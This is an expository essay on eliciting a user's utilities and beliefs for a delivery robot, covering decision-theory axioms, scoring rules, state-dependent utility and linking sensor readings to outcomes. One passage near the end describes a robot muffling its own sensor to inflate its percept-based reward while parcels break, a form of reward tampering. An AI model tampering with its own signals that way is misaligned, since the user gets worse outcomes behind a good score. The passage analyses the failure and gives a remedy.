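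A gain of 0.0015 on a single delivery would hardly justify interrupting anyone with a question. In Boutilier's tests, each question carried a penalty of between 0.01 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the robot can use the same answer on every trip, and over a thousand deliveries it would be worth about one and a half parcels delivered on time.

Suppose the observer gives the wrong answer 3 per cent of the time, the error rate in Boutilier's tests. If she says she prefers the late parcel, there is a chance of about 0.21 that her answer is wrong. Careful is then worth 0.934 on average, which is less than fast, so her answer wouldn't change the choice. Asking about a different cut-off wouldn't change it either. But if the engineer repeats the question and she confirms her preference, careful rises to about 0.964 and becomes the better choice, assuming that her errors are independent. A single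 question is therefore worth nothing, but a plan to ask up to two is worth about 0.0013.

Boutilier's main objection to an earlier approach by Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr is that it judges each question by its immediate benefit, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. In his example, the user likes two neighbouring outcomes in a ring of six, but the system doesn't know which two. One decision is sure to produce a seventh outcome, worth about 0.75. Each of the other decisions leads to one of two neighbours in the ring, with equal chances. Learning that the user likes a particular outcome raises the value of the best gamble to about 0.725, which is still less than the safe option, so a system that looks only one question ahead never asks. Learning which neighbour she also likes would raise it to 0.95.

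Planning over whole sequences takes a lot of computation because both the possible utility functions and the possible questions form a continuum. Boutilier computed approximate values in advance, so choosing a question during the conversation took only a few hundredths of a second. He called the results preliminary. The program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions because its approximations were too loose.

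The calculation also needs a starting distribution for *v*, and the engineer may have no good grounds for one. The regret method from the previous section needs only the bounds:

| Behaviour | Regret if *v* = 0.7 | Regret if *v* = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Careful | 0.264 | 0 | 0.264 |

The recommendation is Fast, and the observer can lose at most 0.03 by accepting it. If that is too much, asking the question at 0.969 removes all of the regret whichever way she answers, while a question at 0.8 would do so only if she preferred the gamble. The best question is the same under both approaches, but it is more important under the regret approach, because the most she could lose without it is about twenty times its expected gain. An engineer with a rough idea of what customers usually say should probably use the distribution, since the regret figure is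 based entirely on an observer who doesn't mind lateness at all.

### When answers affect later questions

When each question depends on the previous answer, people with a stake in later questions have a reason to answer strategically. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies this problem in economic experiments, where researchers pay participants according to their choices. These experiments often use a price list, a series of choices between a fixed lottery and a sure amount that rises with each choice.

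Suppose a participant values a lottery that pays 1 or 0 with equal chances at 0.5. The experimenter repeatedly asks whether she prefers the lottery or a sure amount, which starts at 0.1 and rises in steps of 0.1. If she answers all ten questions and the experimenter pays out one at random, she does best by answering honestly. To save time, the experimenter might stop as soon as she prefers the sure amount and then draw from the questions asked so far. An honest participant would then stop at 0.6 and expect about 0.517, but she could expect 0.55 by pretending to prefer the lottery until the sure amount reaches 1.

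Echenique and Prasad show two solutions. Under fairly mild assumptions, each true value leads to a different stopping point, so the experimenter can infer the true value from the reported one. Alternatively, the experimenter can use a payment that depends only on the final decision and is designed to give the participant no reason to lie, even when each question halves the range. Five such questions would narrow the range for the observer's *v* from 0.3 to less than 0.01.

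An observer who sets the objective for her own deliveries gains nothing by misleading the engineer, because the robot would then serve her worse. Misleading answers are a more serious problem if the engineer pays her for her answers, or if her answers also affect how the robot treats other people's parcels.

### Scoring a stated probability

The engineer also needs the observer's probability that a fast trip breaks the contents. He can get it from a choice, as he got the utility. If she finds a fast trip exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.95 chance of an intact, punctual parcel and a 0.05 chance of a broken one, her probability of breakage is 0.05. He could also ask her for the number and give her a reason to report it carefully.

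A scoring rule sets a reward or penalty that depends on the reported probability and on what then happens. It is proper if a person does best, by her own expectation, when she reports what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The quadratic rule charges her (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is her report and *x* is 1 if the contents are broken and 0 if they aren't. For a report of 0.05, the penalty is 0.0025 if they are intact and 0.9025 if they are broken. If she believes 0.05, she expects to pay:

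0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475

A report of 0.02 would raise this to 0.0484, and a report of 0.10 to 0.05. In general, a person who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on her report, and it is zero only when she reports her true belief.

Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *r* and *x*, her expected penalty would be 0.095 for an honest report of 0.05 but only 0.05 for a report of zero, so she would report no risk of breakage.

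The quadratic rule gives her only a weak incentive to correct a small misreport. Understating the risk by 0.03 raises her expected penalty by 0.0009, which is nine cents if a full unit is worth a hundred euros. If the penalty is in money, her attitude to risk can also distort her report. Experimenters often avoid this by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Even then, explaining the rule may make reports less accurate. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) cites an experiment by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson in which people reported their beliefs more accurately when told only that honesty maximised their expected payment than when given a full description of the payments.

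All of this requires somebody to find out *x*. The parcel's observer sees only the outside of the box, and the engineer who pays her may too. Suppose she believes that four out of five breakages leave no mark, and that a box with intact contents never looks damaged. If he scores her on visible damage, her best report is 0.01, although she thinks the chance of breakage is 0.05. The rule still works properly, but it elicits her probability of visible damage instead of breakage. If the engineer then entered 0.01 into the robot's objective as the chance of breakage, he would understate the risk by a factor of five, even though the observer had been honest.

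He can restore the incentive by opening one box in ten, picked at random, and scoring her only on those. The expected penalty for each possible report then shrinks to a tenth, so 0.05 is again her best report. He must not pick the boxes by how they look, because the breakage rate among dented boxes differs from the rate among all boxes. If nobody can ever open a box, he has to rely on an unpaid answer or a hypothetical choice, and no later event will show whether she was careful.

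### Asking without changing the decision

Suppose the engineer lets the observer choose the robot's speed and then asks how confident she is in her choice. If he pays her for stating her confidence, she may choose a different speed.

Pęski and Stewart start from a multiple-choice question. Suppose a participant thinks answers A and B are equally likely and is sure that C is wrong. If she picks A and honestly reports a probability of one half that it is correct, her expected quadratic penalty is 0.25. If she picks C and reports a probability of zero, her penalty is zero. When the reward for a correct answer is small enough, she does better by choosing an answer she knows is wrong.

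In their model, a person chooses an action whose payoff depends on an unknown state of the world, and then reports her expectation of some quantity that depends on both the action and the state. They call a question incentivizable if there is a payment scheme that, whatever she believes, makes an honest report uniquely best and does not change which actions are best for her.

They prove that a question always meets this standard if it is "aligned" with the payoff. The simplest aligned quantity is the payoff plus any amount that depends only on the state. The researcher may also rescale and shift this quantity, and can do so differently for each action. A person's expected payoff therefore meets the standard in every decision problem, and so does her expected regret, the average amount by which her action will fall short of the best action in hindsight.

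The payment comes from a mechanism by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. In the multiple-choice case, the participant reports the probability that her answer is correct, and the researcher draws a number *z* at random between 0 and 1. If her report is at least *z*, she wins a prize when her answer is correct. Otherwise she wins the prize with probability *z*. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports it honestly, her chance of the prize is (1 + *q*²)/2, which rises with *q*. She therefore still wants the answer most likely to be correct. Under the quadratic rule, by contrast, she prefers any answer she is sure about, even if she is sure it is wrong.

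Many questions that researchers commonly ask fail the test. Two actions are adjacent if, for some belief, they are the only two best actions. Pęski and Stewart prove that an incentivizable question must be aligned with the payoff on every adjacent pair. This condition is also sufficient if the adjacent pairs form a network without loops, as they often do when the actions have a natural order. If there are at least four actions, every pair is adjacent, and the payoffs are sufficiently independent, the question must be aligned across all the actions together. Under those conditions, researchers can ask "How likely is it that you chose the right answer?" when only right answers earn anything, but not when near misses earn half. On an exam with several questions, they can ask for the expected score but not for the probability of scoring above a threshold. For example, someone who faces the same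 four-option question four times can guarantee one correct answer by giving a different answer each time, though her expected score might be higher if she repeated her best guess.

Suppose that any parcel contents that survive a fast trip would also survive a careful one. The observer then gives probability 0.95 to contents that survive a trip at either speed, 0.03 to contents that survive only a careful trip, and 0.02 to contents that survive neither. If she chooses fast, she will regret it only in the second case, where she gets 0 and could have had 0.8, so her expected regret is 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024. If she chooses careful, she gives up 0.2 in the first case, so her expected regret is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19.

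Paying her for an honest answer about regret is harder than one would guess from these numbers. Pęski and Stewart assume that the researcher observes both the action and the state, but opening the box after a fast trip shows only whether the vase broke, not whether it would have survived a careful trip. Asking about expected payoff is easier, because the engineer can work out the actual payoff from the box's contents and the arrival time alone.

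The regret figure is useful to the engineer even without payment, because the expected regret of her best choice is the most that further information about the contents could add. By her own beliefs, a perfect sensor on the robot would therefore be worth at most 0.024 per parcel.

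## When utilities and beliefs can be told apart

The engineer used multiplication to turn the observer's 0.8 for a late parcel into 0.784 for a careful trip. This step is valid only if the observer's preferences satisfy a set of axioms. Even then, separating her beliefs from her values also requires assuming that an outcome is worth the same to her whatever else is true.

### The axioms behind the standard gamble

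John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) gave four axioms for preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes to this:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
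- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes a chance *p* of B at least as much as the same chance of A, when both lotteries give C otherwise.

Continuity guarantees that some probability, here 0.8, makes her indifferent between the standard gamble and the late parcel. Independence then lets the engineer replace the late parcel with that gamble when he values a careful trip, provided she cares only about the overall probability of each outcome.

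Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function *u* ranks all the lotteries by expected utility. Any other function that does so has the form *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* positive. On the earlier scale with "broken" at 10 and "intact and on time" at 11, "late" has to be 10.8. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, he also can't compare two customers' utilities. Both may answer 0.8 although one of them cares far more about her parcels.

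The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. If an observer preferred the fast service to the careful one, the careful one to a third, and the third to the fast one, she would pay a little for each swap and end up with the service she started with.

Continuity looks less compelling when an outcome is terrible. Most people say they would not accept any chance of dying for ten dollars, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. A robot whose objective allowed no risk of injury could never leave the depot, because every trip carries some risk.

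The Allais paradox is the best-known counterexample to independence. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets to $2,400 on 34. The two choices differ only in 66 of the tickets, which pay $2,400 under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second. No utility function fits both preferences, so an observer who holds them has no utilities for the engineer to find unless the outcomes are redescribed, for example to include regret.

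### Adding the observer's own beliefs

In a lottery somebody announces the chances. Nobody has announced the chance that a fast trip breaks a vase, and the observer's 0.05 is her own opinion. Leonard Savage (1954) showed how to obtain probabilities and utilities together, from preferences between acts whose consequences depend on the state of the world. He used six axioms:

- P1: her preferences between acts are complete and transitive.
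- P2, the sure-thing principle: where two acts have the same consequences, what those consequences are doesn't affect her preference between the acts.
- P3, state neutrality: she ranks consequences in the same order given any event that she doesn't treat as irrelevant to her choices.
- P4: if she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would do so whatever the prize.
- P5: she prefers at least one act to another.
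- P6: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states so finely that changing either act's consequence within any single piece wouldn't reverse the preference.

If she satisfies all six, she ranks acts by expected utility, with a single probability function and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero and unit. Her preferences between bets reveal her probabilities. For example, if she would rather win a bonus if the vase survives than if a coin lands heads, she thinks survival is more likely than heads.

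The sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the decision maker's acts don't influence which state obtains. A smoker who takes her own life span as the state violates this condition, because quitting changes how long she lives. To meet it, she has to take her body's propensity to react to smoke as the state. The parcel example meets the condition because its states are whether the contents would survive a given trip, which is settled before the robot picks a speed.

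### Two descriptions of one observer

Suppose a parcel is fragile with probability 0.2 and sturdy with probability 0.8. Fast trips break a quarter of fragile parcels, careful trips break a tenth, and sturdy parcels never break. The overall probability of breakage is then 0.05 for a fast trip and 0.02 for a careful one, which matches the observer's beliefs. For a fragile parcel, a fast trip is worth 0.75 and a careful trip 0.72. For a sturdy parcel, a fast trip is worth 1 and a careful trip 0.8.

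Now change her probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, and multiply her utilities by 0.4 when the parcel is fragile and by 1.6 when it is sturdy. For a fast trip, the sums before and after are:

0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.95

0.5 × (0.4 × 0.75) + 0.5 × (1.6 × 1) = 0.95

The careful trip's expected utility stays at 0.784, and every other action's is also unchanged, because 0.5 × 0.4 is 0.2 and 0.5 × 1.6 is 0.8. A woman who thinks fragile parcels are rare and cares equally about both kinds therefore makes the same choices as a woman who thinks half of all parcels are fragile and cares a quarter as much about those as about the rest.

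Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a general recipe, which the economist Edi Karni often uses, for changing probabilities and utilities without changing the choices they imply. The recipe multiplies the probability of each state by any positive number, divides the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Savage's axioms don't rule this out. P3 requires only that the order of consequences be the same in every state, and dividing utilities by a positive number preserves their order. Savage's probabilities are unique once we assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state, but the observer's choices can't confirm this assumption. All they establish about her beliefs is that she gives a probability above zero to any event in which she cares what happens.

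The robot behaves the same either way here, but its behavior can differ when it has its own probability that the parcel is fragile. Suppose it can also use a padded crate, in which nothing breaks but the parcel arrives slightly late. The observer gives an intact, slightly late parcel a utility of 0.9, so she still prefers fast, by 0.95 to 0.9. But the robot thinks the parcel has a 50% chance of being fragile, and it combines this belief with whichever utilities the engineer has loaded.

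| Utilities loaded into the robot | Fast | Padded crate |
|---|---|---|
| The same in both states | 0.875 | 0.9 |
| Multiplied by 0.4 (fragile) and 1.6 (sturdy) | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The robot uses the crate in one case and goes fast in the other, and the engineer could not tell from the observer's past choices which the observer would want.

The two descriptions lead to the same choice if the robot starts from her probability and revises it. Evidence that is four times as likely with a fragile parcel as with a sturdy one raises the probability that the parcel is fragile from 0.2 to 0.5 in one description and from 0.5 to 0.8 in the other, and the robot chooses the crate in both. The engineer therefore has to separate her beliefs from her values only if he means to replace her beliefs.

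### Aumann's letter and the repairs

Robert Aumann raised the problem in correspondence with Leonard Savage, which Jacques Drèze published with an essay of his own as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Aumann describes a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Someone tries to learn how likely the man thinks she is to survive by letting him bet money on the result. But money may have a different value to him if she dies, so his bets may not show what he believes about her chances.

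Baccelli considers four ways Mr. Smith might react to his wife's death. Suppose he thinks she has a one-half chance of surviving, and each sum *x* is worth *x* to him if she does.

If her death would make Mr. Smith more cautious, so that *x* is then worth only √*x* to him, his bets are inconsistent. Take an event that has a probability of one tenth and can occur only if she lives. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on that event than on her death, since 0.1 × 100 exceeds 0.5 × 10. For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 exceeds 0.1 × 9. This violates P4, so the engineer would at least notice a problem. The engineer would also notice if Mr. Smith became an ascetic and preferred less money to more, which violates P3.

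The other two reactions satisfy all of Savage's axioms. If Mr. Smith would enjoy everything half as much without his wife, Savage's method puts his probability that she will survive at two thirds, although he believes it is one half. If nothing would matter to him without her, he places no value on winning a bet on her death, so the method implies that he is certain she will live.

The natural reply is to describe the outcomes more fully, so that "a hundred dollars as a widower" and "a hundred dollars with his wife alive" are different outcomes and each can have a single utility. But this adds to the impossible acts that Gaifman and Liu objected to, such as one that gives Mr. Smith the money and his wife's company in the state where she dies. Savage replied to Aumann that the difficulty was serious and that he would accept it until something better came along. He was willing to talk of such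 consequences even where the language sounded grotesque.

Drèze's solution uses cases in which people can influence the events they are uncertain about. Suppose the sender offers to replace any fragile contents with sturdy ones if the observer accepts a late delivery. If an outcome has the same utility in both states, the offer is worth 0.8 and she turns it down for the alternative, which is worth 0.95. With the rescaled utilities, the offer is worth 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 and she takes it. The two descriptions now predict different choices because the offer moves probability from one state to the other. One refusal isn't conclusive, since adding a constant to her utilities in one state and subtracting it in the other could also explain it. The engineer would therefore need several choices of this kind, and an observer with some control over what gets sent. According to Baccelli (2019), in *The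 Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, the prevailing view in the literature is that the problem is solvable only when people have such influence, but he thinks there are grounds to reject this view.

Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind (1983) used a different kind of evidence, the observer's preferences under probabilities that someone else stipulates. The engineer asks, "If you knew that half the parcels were fragile, would you want the crate?" An observer who values outcomes equally in both states says yes, and one with the rescaled utilities says no. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* gives another version, which adds a second preference relation to the one over acts. The second relation ranks lotteries whose prizes are combinations of a state and an outcome, such as "fragile and late". Both relations must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree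 with each other within each state.

The drawback is that the observer's actions can't reveal these preferences, because she can't choose whether her parcel is fragile. Baccelli argues that every complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way. This is awkward for economists who accept only choices as evidence, but less so for an engineer who already planned to interview the observer. The question about the crate is also the same one the robot will face if it uses its own probability. However, the observer faces no consequences for answering carelessly.

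Paying the observer for her answers doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose she believes the vase has a 0.05 chance of breaking. Under the quadratic scoring rule from the previous section, 0.05 is her best report only if a euro is worth the same to her whether or not the vase breaks. If the vase is an heirloom and money would mean half as much to her after it broke, penalties in that case would matter half as much. Her best report would then be 0.025/0.975, or about 0.026, and the engineer would overestimate her confidence in the robot because her grief had changed what money is worth to her.

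### Jeffrey and Bolker: mixing without states

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory (1965) drops the division into acts, states and consequences. Everything a person can believe or want is a proposition, including "the robot goes fast". The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. The theory doesn't require people to rank impossible acts, and it allows the robot's speed to influence anything.

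The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for the theory. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, it needs an axiom called averaging, which says that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" is never better than both or worse than both. It also needs impartiality, which makes it possible to tell from preferences when two equally good propositions are equally probable. Jeffrey said of impartiality that it "is there because we need it". The propositions must also be endlessly divisible, and any proposition can be divided further by adding the result of another coin toss.

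This greater freedom weakens the uniqueness result. Write P for probability and V for desirability. The new pair

P′ = P × (*c*V + *d*)  and  V′ = (*a*V + *b*) / (*c*V + *d*)

fits exactly the same preferences, as long as *c*V + *d* is positive throughout and equals 1 for the proposition that is always true, and *ad* exceeds *bc*. V′ then rises whenever V does, so the ranking can't change.

To see the size of the effect, suppose the observer thinks the robot is equally likely to go fast or go carefully, and let *a* = 1.0665, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.5665.

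| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, intact | 0.475 | 1 | 0.507 | 1 |
| Fast, broken | 0.025 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Careful, intact | 0.490 | 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.883 |
| Careful, broken | 0.010 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 |

Fast still has a higher expected utility than careful, now 0.973 to 0.872. But her probability that a fast trip breaks the contents has fallen from 0.05 to 0.027, and her utility for a late parcel has risen from 0.8 to 0.883. Her beliefs change here even though each outcome has the same value in every state, whereas the fragile-and-sturdy example relied on making an outcome's value depend on the state.

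Even the order of her probabilities has changed, since "careful, intact" was more likely than "fast, intact" before and is less likely afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Notes to Decision Theory* (2020) that a reversal somewhere is unavoidable, because two probability functions that ranked all of these infinitely many propositions the same way would be the same function.

*Policy Alignment* notes informally that giving an event a very low probability can lead to the same choices as caring very little what happens if it occurs. The essay uses this to argue that a helpful agent should keep a person's beliefs and values together, which bears on whose probabilities the agent should use.

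More evidence can remove the freedom. The forum discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions two conditions that restore uniqueness. One is that utility is unbounded. The other is that judgements about which of two things is more probable are taken as basic instead of being inferred from preferences. If utilities are unbounded both above and below, *c* must be zero, because any other value would make some new probability negative. Unbounded utility can't be assumed for parcels, whose utilities run from 0 to 1.

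Judgements of probability are easier to obtain. In the standard gamble, the engineer announces a chance of 0.8. The transformed observer would have to treat this as 0.883, which produces her new utility for a late parcel. If the engineer can assume that she takes announced chances at face value, *c* must be zero, which rules out the transformation. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends Jeffrey's theory, thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preferences alone to determine what a person believes.

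### An observer who makes mistakes

All of these results assume that the observer makes the best choice given her own utilities and beliefs. If she might also choose badly, how she makes choices is a third unknown for the engineer, along with her utilities and beliefs.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) divide a person's behaviour into her preferences and a planner, the procedure that turns preferences into choices. Behaviour alone never determines this division. An observer who always picks fast may have the utilities 1, 0.8 and 0 and maximise expected utility. She may instead have the utilities −1, −0.8 and 0 and minimise expected utility, in which case she picks fast because its expected utility is −0.95, lower than the other option's −0.784. Or she may want nothing and pick fast by habit.

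Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when too many fit a person's behaviour, fails here. Turning a maximiser of some utility function into a minimiser of its negative takes only two minus signs, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The explanation most people would accept, in which the person has ordinary wishes and many human biases, may well be more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to describe the biases.

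The engineer needs to separate the observer's preferences from the observer's beliefs, because the robot will maximise those preferences in situations the observer has never faced. A robot that maximised utilities of −1, −0.8 and 0, for example, would break every parcel it could. Physicists similarly divide a single record of events into laws and starting conditions, and they could choose laws that leave the starting conditions to explain everything. This doesn't make physics hopeless, because a physicist who chooses an odd division can still predict correctly.

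Most replies therefore add information beyond the observed behaviour. According to *Policy Alignment*, Armstrong himself is optimistic that human values can be inferred, because we know a great deal about people before we watch them choose. Machine learning researchers often build in a little of this knowledge by assuming that a person is more likely to choose an option the better it is for her, which rules out the minimiser. Others program known biases into the model, or have the system learn the biases along with the preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that either approach is enough. A list of known biases may omit an important one, and a system that learns biases still needs some limit on which errors are possible.

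Psychology can supply such limits. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which children see a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and receive the treats on the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five, although they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their preferences from their choices alone would conclude that they wanted fewer treats. We can reject that conclusion because we already know that small children want more treats. Sotala proposes to make this kind of knowledge systematic by defining values through the feelings attached to a person's concepts.

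The parcel's engineer can rely on a modest version of it. He assumes that the observer understands the question about the gamble, that she wants intact parcels, and that when she says "I got that wrong" she is usually right. Her behaviour can't prove any of this, since a sufficiently perverse observer would say the same words. But he assumes the same of everyone he talks to, and if he stopped, he would have to doubt far more than the utilities.

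### When she has no answer

The engineer may also find no number to elicit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's values can be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them, and that people construct preferences from reasons and values instead of having them ready. They also argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and that a system can have locally coherent preferences that don't fit any single utility function.

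Completeness is the axiom most directly at stake. It requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, even when the options are two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. If preference means what a person would choose, her preferences are automatically complete, because she has to do something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement, and many of them see nothing irrational in lacking one. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating the other axioms.

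A gap in the observer's preferences can look like indifference. Suppose she has no preference between a late parcel and a 0.8 chance of an intact, punctual one. If she is truly indifferent, she should prefer a 0.82 chance to the late parcel. If she still can't say, and only begins to prefer the gamble at 0.9, the engineer should record a range of probabilities over which she has no preference, not a single point of indifference.

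The best defence of using expected utility for the parcel robot is that it can tolerate gaps in the observer's utilities that don't affect the decision. A range from 0.75 to 0.9 for a late parcel settles the choice of speed as well as 0.8 did, because the whole range lies below the critical value of 0.969. Similarly, the observer may find it obscene to value an injury in parcels, but she can be sure that the robot injuring someone by knocking them down is worse than the earlier threshold of −15.65 without having an exact figure in mind. If her range straddles the critical value, the engineer has to go back to her, because inventing a midpoint would hide that she hasn't decided.

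Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for this defence, since they call learning reward functions from people unsuitable beyond narrow tasks and contexts where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. Delivering mugs and vases is a narrow task, and most customers trade speed against breakage when they choose a courier. The defence is weaker for agents with broader jobs. An assistant that managed the observer's whole week would run into conflicts she has never resolved. It would also run into changes in what she wants, and Sotala points out that a fixed utility function doesn't model these.

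Another part of their objection applies even to a narrow task, because expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. An observer who assigned a utility of −1 to an injury to a stranger would satisfy every axiom in this section. The robot would go fast for her, since 0.9405 − 0.01 = 0.9305 is well above 0.784. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold the robot to standards for its role, agreed on by everyone with a stake in it. The pedestrian has such a stake, and questioning the observer, however carefully, would not account for it.

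## Linking the agent's states to the observer's outcomes

To connect the robot's shock readings to the observer's outcomes, the engineer needs the probability of each outcome given each reading and action. These probabilities make up the linking distribution, P(*o* | *x*, *a*), where *x* is the percept (here, the shock reading), *a* is the action and *o* is the outcome.

With them he can use the observer's expected utility, given the percept and the action, as the robot's objective:

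*R*(*x*, *a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) × *u*(*o*)

The only inputs to *R* are percepts and actions, so the robot can evaluate it without any notion of a vase.

In the parcel example, the robot takes its shock reading while it loads a parcel for a fast trip. A high reading means the parcel was knocked, and driving slowly won't repair a vase that cracked at the depot. So the robot can either deliver the parcel fast, or leave it behind and carry an identical one carefully. A parcel delivered fast arrives broken with probability 0.5 after a high reading and 0.02 after a low one. The replacement arrives late and is broken with probability 0.02, like any parcel carried carefully, so it is worth 0.784 whatever the first parcel's reading.

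| Reading | Deliver fast | Fetch a careful replacement | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.784 | Replace |
| Low | 0.98 | 0.784 | Deliver |

If half of fast trips give a high reading, a robot that follows this table averages 0.5 × 0.784 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.882. Without the sensor, it would have to treat all parcels alike, averaging 0.74 if it delivered them all and 0.784 if it replaced them all.

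The engineer can estimate the link by opening boxes. If he checks twenty fast parcels that had high readings and finds ten broken, his estimate is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.11. That is precise enough here, because delivery is the better action only when the chance of breakage is below 0.216. He needs records of the reading, what the robot did and what was in the box.

The share of high readings affects how much the policy is worth, but not what the robot should do. If only one reading in sixteen were high, the same policy would be worth 0.968, compared with 0.95 for delivering everything. The robot's figures would then also match the observer's 0.05 probability of breakage on a fast trip. With one reading in two high, they imply a probability of 0.26, and the next section discusses this disagreement.

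### Why choosing reading by reading gives the best policy

Let π be a policy, so that π(*x*) is the action it gives for percept *x*, and let *V*(π) be the observer's expected utility when the robot follows it. By the law of total expectation, an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by the size of each group. Grouping the trips by reading gives:

*V*(π) = Σₓ P(*x*) × *R*(*x*, π(*x*))

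Let π* be a policy that picks an action with the highest *R* for each reading *x*. For any policy π and any reading *x*, *R*(*x*, π(*x*)) is at most *R*(*x*, π*(*x*)). Probabilities are never negative, so multiplying both sides by P(*x*) and summing over the readings preserves the inequality. Therefore *V*(π) is at most *V*(π*), and no policy that uses only this percept beats π*.

A robot with a second percept might do better. If it could tell for certain which parcels would arrive broken, it would replace exactly those, and its policy would have a value of 0.944. A new percept can't lower the best achievable value, because the robot could ignore it.

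The argument also relies on each reading being a separate problem. If the depot held only ten replacements a day, using one after this high reading might leave none for the next, and the robot would have to plan across parcels. When the robot makes several choices in a row, *x* has to be its whole history of percepts and actions, and the value of each action depends on what the robot will do later.

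### What the probabilities have to satisfy

The proof compares all the actions open to the robot, so each action needs its own probabilities. For instance, the robot could carry the knocked parcel carefully instead of replacing it, but the engineer's twenty boxes provide no data on that option. If the knock did all the damage, the careful trip is worth about 0.4. If the fast driving did most of it, the trip could be worth close to 0.784. The engineer can run some trials, ask the observer for her estimate, or remove the option from the robot's program. Leaving the cell blank is risky because the software will fill it with a default, and one copied from the low readings would make the robot deliver cracked vases at low speed.

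The probabilities also have to describe what happens when the robot acts, which past records may not show. Suppose the figures come from a time when depot staff carried the parcels. Out of a hundred parcels with high readings, 50 would have arrived broken, but the staff heard china rattling in 45 of these and replaced them. They delivered the other 55, of which five were broken. In the records, the breakage rate after a high reading is therefore 5 in 55, or 0.09, so delivery looks worth 0.91. A robot that can't hear the rattle would deliver all hundred, and half the vases would arrive broken.

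Causal notation marks the difference with P(*o* | *x*, do(*a*)), where "do" means someone sets the action from outside instead of finding it in the records. The reading *x* doesn't need a "do" because it is evidence about the vase, and it would be just as useful if it had no influence on the vase.

Finally, the probabilities must stay the same when the robot adopts the new policy. Suppose the packers get tired of fetching replacements and cushion the sensor, so that half of the parcels that would have given a high reading now give a low one. Low readings then make up three quarters of the total, and the chance of breakage after a low reading rises from 0.02 to 0.18. A robot still using the old table would calculate its performance as 0.25 × 0.784 + 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.931, an apparent improvement on 0.882, when the observer's actual figure would be 0.811.

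The robot could do the same thing to itself. If it learns to collect as much *R* as possible over many trips, and muffling the sensor is among its actions, it can make every reading low and score 0.98 per parcel while the observer gets 0.74. Hibbard found this weakness in rewards contained in percepts. The remedy is to count the muffling as part of *x*. A low reading from a muffled sensor carries no information, so delivery after it is worth only 0.74. After muffling, the robot would then do best to replace everything, which scores 0.784 per parcel, 0.098 less than it could score without muffling.

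### Building an agent that doesn't share its user's terms

Shapiro and Schachter treat the gap between percepts and outcomes as a problem of trust. They identify necessary conditions for trust when a user and an artifact frame a problem differently, and prove that it is always possible to create these conditions. The proof is constructive, so it also shows how to create them.

A year later, Shapiro and Gervasio described a construction of this kind and credited its proof to Shapiro's 2001 doctoral thesis. The construction assumes structural value alignment, a condition under which the agent can affect the human's utility only through features that the agent also cares about. Her utility is then conditionally independent of the agent's action, meaning that once we know those features, the action gives no further information about it.

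Suppose the robot's reward depends only on the arrival time and the loading shock. The robot could save time by throwing parcels over the garden wall, which would break vases without making either feature worse, so the condition fails. The engineer could restore the condition by adding a sensor for the shock on landing, provided that the throw harms the vase only through that shock.

Once the condition holds, the engineer can adjust the reward values to get functional value alignment, where the agent always chooses the action its user would prefer. In Shapiro and Gervasio's approach, the engineer first equips the agent with surrogate features, which stand in for some of the things that determine the user's utility. The engineer then asks the user for her expected utility in each situation the agent can perceive, and uses these values as the agent's rewards.

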